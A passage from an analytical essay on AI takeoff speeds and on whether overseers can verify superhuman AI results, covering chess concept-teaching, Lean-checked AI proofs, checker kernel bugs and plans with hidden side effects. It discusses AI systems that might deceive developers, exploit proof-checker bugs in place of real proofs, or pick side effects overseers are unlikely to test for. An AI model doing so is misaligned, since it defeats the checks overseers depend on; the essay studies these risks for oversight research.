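Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce large gains that had been easy to reach all along. AI developers already select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should have made the easy gains. On this view, a weaker system that is nearly as useful will come before any system that transforms the world.

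He turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" path would be faster than any in history.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano added that weaker systems will transform research, including alignment research, before AI can decisively overpower humanity. The book's critics similarly describe a chain of systems, each helping to align the next. MacAskill also rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can see how a system behaves in new situations and retrain it if they dislike the result.

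The chain works only if systems become useful for alignment research before they become dangerous, and smooth progress doesn't guarantee that order. Yudkowsky suspects the reverse, because a system that understands minds and deception well enough to solve alignment may also understand them well enough to deceive its developers. Suppose AI capability rises steadily by 14 points a year on some index, and AI becomes dangerous at 170 but useful for solving alignment only at 180. It would then become dangerous about eight and a half months before it became useful.

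A system need not become useful for alignment research all at once, though. People can check some kinds of alignment research by experiment, so a system may help with those well before it could solve the whole problem. Anthropic's automated researchers have already helped with weak-to-strong training, but their results could be checked against known answers, which the hardest parts of alignment lack.

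### Observations since 2025

The capability index supports the view of Christiano and the book's critics. New records have come in small steps, and the largest jump, with the first reasoning models, equaled about a year of progress. AI also sped up research at AI companies while people were still directing it, as Christiano expected. Weak systems have failed visibly. For example, AI agents compromised Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training.

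Abilities have also arrived unevenly, which counts against the idea of a single core that brings every ability with it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group gave six models some of its staff's tasks in November 2026. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's capability index. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these systems have not reached the threshold yet.

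The pace of AI progress favors Yudkowsky and Soares's view. On ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to test reasoning in unfamiliar situations, models went from scoring almost nothing to earning most of the available score in eight months. World output is still growing by only a few percent a year, while research inside at least one AI company may already have doubled in speed. If Cotra's naive extrapolation were right, superintelligence would arrive long before the economy could complete a four-year doubling, and Christiano's prediction would probably fail.

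The good behavior of current systems favors neither side, because both expect it. Critics of the book think alignment training works, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that can't win has little reason to rebel. Failures in weak systems are more informative, since developers can check whether a fix still works in the next, more capable version.

AI systems have also moved beyond their overseers' understanding without large jumps in capability. In the three and a half years after GPT-4, no jump on the index was worth much more than a year of progress, yet by the end of that period Claude had helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists cannot verify by reading.

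## Whether people can check work they could not have produced

Number theorists may yet come to understand the Riemann proof, but philosophers disagree about whether people could always come to understand such work, even with unlimited time. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that has an explanation. In his view, minds differ in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with computers. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. A monkey is closed to the theory of electrons, and McGinn thinks people are closed to the theory of how brains produce consciousness.

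If Deutsch is right, no AI system differs from its overseers in kind, and they could learn any idea it uses with enough patient teaching, though they may run out of time. If McGinn is right, overseers may never grasp some ideas, however well a system explains them, and a debate that depends on one of those ideas ends at a step the judge can't assess. But an overseer may be able to check a result even if she can't understand the theory behind it, just as a monkey that knows nothing about electrons can see whether a lamp is on.

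A middle view is that people could understand any AI result in principle, but it may take them too long. Suppose a team of mathematicians needs three years to understand a major AI result, and AI systems produce ten such results a year. Thirty teams can keep up. If the pace triples and the number of teams stays the same, the teams never get to two out of every three results, although they could have understood any one of them. The gap between people and AI is then one of degree for each result, but overseers still have to decide what to do with work that nobody understands.

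An overseer may need to do more than understand a result. She may also need to confirm that it is right, which she can do without understanding it, and to know whether it is safe to use, which she may not learn from understanding it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct experiment on whether people can learn from a superhuman system comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

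They started from positions in which AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal activity after move t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ its activity after move t of the inferior one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

A list that meets this condition may represent something AlphaZero was aiming for, such as more active pieces. The researchers kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people. The concept also had to be teachable, meaning that seeing examples of it helped another AI program that didn't already know it.

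Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
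| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king so much that in one variation White could safely give up the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what the pawn move changed.

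These gaps seem to be differences of degree, since a few examples narrowed them. But the study had no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Teaching also failed in some cases. One concept involved using extra space to make up for having fewer pieces or pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

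A bigger limitation is that the researchers discarded any concept that another AI program couldn't learn, so ideas that people can't learn may never have reached the grandmasters. A harder test of Deutsch's view would include the discarded concepts. Chess players are also used to learning from examples of good play. In the published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the researchers say that people may need a new language to learn such ideas in other fields.

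### AI proofs that people have tried to read

AI systems have also proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial turns strings of bits into numbers between 0 and 1, and those numbers vary enough from one string to another, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on the number. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with dramatically fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

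In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that it had found with an internal Claude model. It shows that for a polynomial of degree d, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he hasn't yet understood the proof, but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. The conjecture had been open for seventeen years, yet specialists could follow the proof within days of the announcement.

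Readers have had more trouble with the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, reported that apparently nobody had understood more than a few of the proofs. One was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that OpenAI's version read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that much of it was unclear. They were still fairly sure it was right, because it had a Lean certificate.

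Other specialists have also accepted results before reading them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a problem on which he had proved a weaker result in 2016. He had not yet looked at OpenAI's solution, but he presumed it was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

The Riemann proof is much longer than any of these. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, about four times the length Landymore gave. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof's code is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the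 ideas for themselves. This fits the middle view best, because the known obstacle is the number of steps, and nobody has yet identified a step that a number theorist could not follow.

AI can also help people read long arguments. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months without settling whether it was correct. About eight hours after posting it, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. By comparison, the Lean community took only a day to certify 17 million lines of code.

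### What a proof checker establishes

A Lean proof is faster to check because it spells out every inference, including steps that a mathematician would never write down. A small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows the rules of the logic. The check doesn't depend on why the theorem is interesting or how anyone found the proof. Sutherland recorded that one independent kernel accepted the full Riemann proof in less than 28 minutes.

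People still have to trust the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do so, but saw no sign of it in the Riemann proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try to exploit a bug unless asked to.

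Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof. They also ran their checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Even a perfect kernel can't verify that a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The attempted statement is that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

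That mistake would do little harm, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets that condition, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion about a, b and c, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it.

A Lean expert can spot such mistakes in a statement of two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. To know that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem,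 presumably because wrong definitions would probably make the theorem false.

The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. But Xena reports that of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

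Independent checking can also require more computing power than the overseer has. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Overseers in his position have to trust a machine that belongs to the company they are checking or find another machine.

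### Correct results with wrong explanations

A certificate for a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the Lean version compiled might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

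Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this type in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to one lemma in the paper, controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough for a certain bound. The closest result in the Lean code requires five, so the code doesn't confirm the paper's stronger claim. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper is correct. They say the Lean code shows that the final theorem is true, but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review.

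An overseer who reads a system's explanation and then sees a certificate for its result may therefore wrongly think she understands the result. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and that a plausible explanation can mislead people. They cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

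### Checking answers without following them

Zhang and colleagues propose that people rely on checks that work no matter how the system found its answer. They call this "verifiability without transparency." One of their examples is Freivalds' check, which tests whether two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) were multiplied correctly. Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The overseer can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications.

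If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such checks. The overseer can accept C without knowing how the system calculated it, and the system can't make a wrong answer more likely to pass by being persuasive.

This works because each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. The conference organizer can get the same kind of guarantee by checking requirements chosen at random from her complete list. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a new economic policy could go wrong, so it's unclear how much passing 90 checks would prove about it. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims that are definitely true or false.

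Results are less dependable when the checks depend on judgment. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020), which Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to very difficult exam questions. Answers that did not change under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

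### From proofs to plans

The contents of a proof also can't hurt anyone. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that, at least in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct, so an ugly proof is as good as an elegant one. But a plan's contents matter because somebody will carry them out. Two plans to eradicate a disease could both succeed and have very different effects on everything else.

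Formal proof can make some work outside mathematics safer. Langley writes about software, where programmers can state what a program must do and prove that it does. This used to take too much work for most projects. The developers of seL4, a core component for operating systems, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. AI can now write many such proofs. But a proof covers only the properties someone has written down. The usual description of a program leaves out the radio waves a computer emits, so a proof would not rule out the cellphone signals in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example.

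Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell from an AI system's output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world they don't fully understand. He has compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the Middle Ages. She might understand the shape of every part and how to put them together, but she wouldn't know that the machine would cool a room, because she doesn't know that a gas gets colder as it expands.

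She could find out by building one. With some physics lessons, she could also learn why it works, so the gap is one of degree. But she still might not know whether the machine was safe. Around 1930, manufacturers introduced refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons. Anyone could confirm that they cooled a refrigerator, and engineers understood how. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. People could understand the danger once someone had explained it, but for more than forty years nobody had known to look for it. Nobody had hidden this danger deliberately, but a system with harmful aims could choose the side effects that its overseers were least likely to test for.

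A recent case from cryptography shows how far experts can get in judging the consequences of an AI result. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic sent several cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Two weeks later their group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concludes that the main finding, a new quantum attack, would need vastly more computation to break the current US standards than known attacks would.

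The new attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly as the encryption is scaled up. Suppose that for encryption of size n, an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the new attack is far slower, taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps against about 2³⁰⁷ for the old one. At n = 8,192, it is faster, taking 2²¹⁹⁷ steps against about 2²⁴⁵⁸. A proof checker could confirm both formulas, but someone would still have to work out which attack is faster at the sizes people use.

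The cryptographers could make this comparison because they had a precise result and a well-developed way to measure its danger. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether this will make real systems easier to break. It recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly, neither of which requires foreseeing the next attack.

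The cryptographers also didn't need to know the AI system's motives, because those don't change how much computation an attack takes. Motives matter more when the overseer can't trace a plan's effects. A system that wants to help her and one that wants to deceive her could propose plans that look equally reasonable, even if only the deceptive system's plan has a hidden side effect. She would therefore have to judge the system as well as the plan.

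She could avoid this by rejecting every plan she can't fully follow. Yudkowsky believes this would leave her with no plan powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is some evidence against this pessimism, because people followed an answer that they had failed to find for seventeen years. But its readers only had to decide whether the argument was valid. An overseer approving a plan to protect the world from dangerous AI would also have to judge how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to it.
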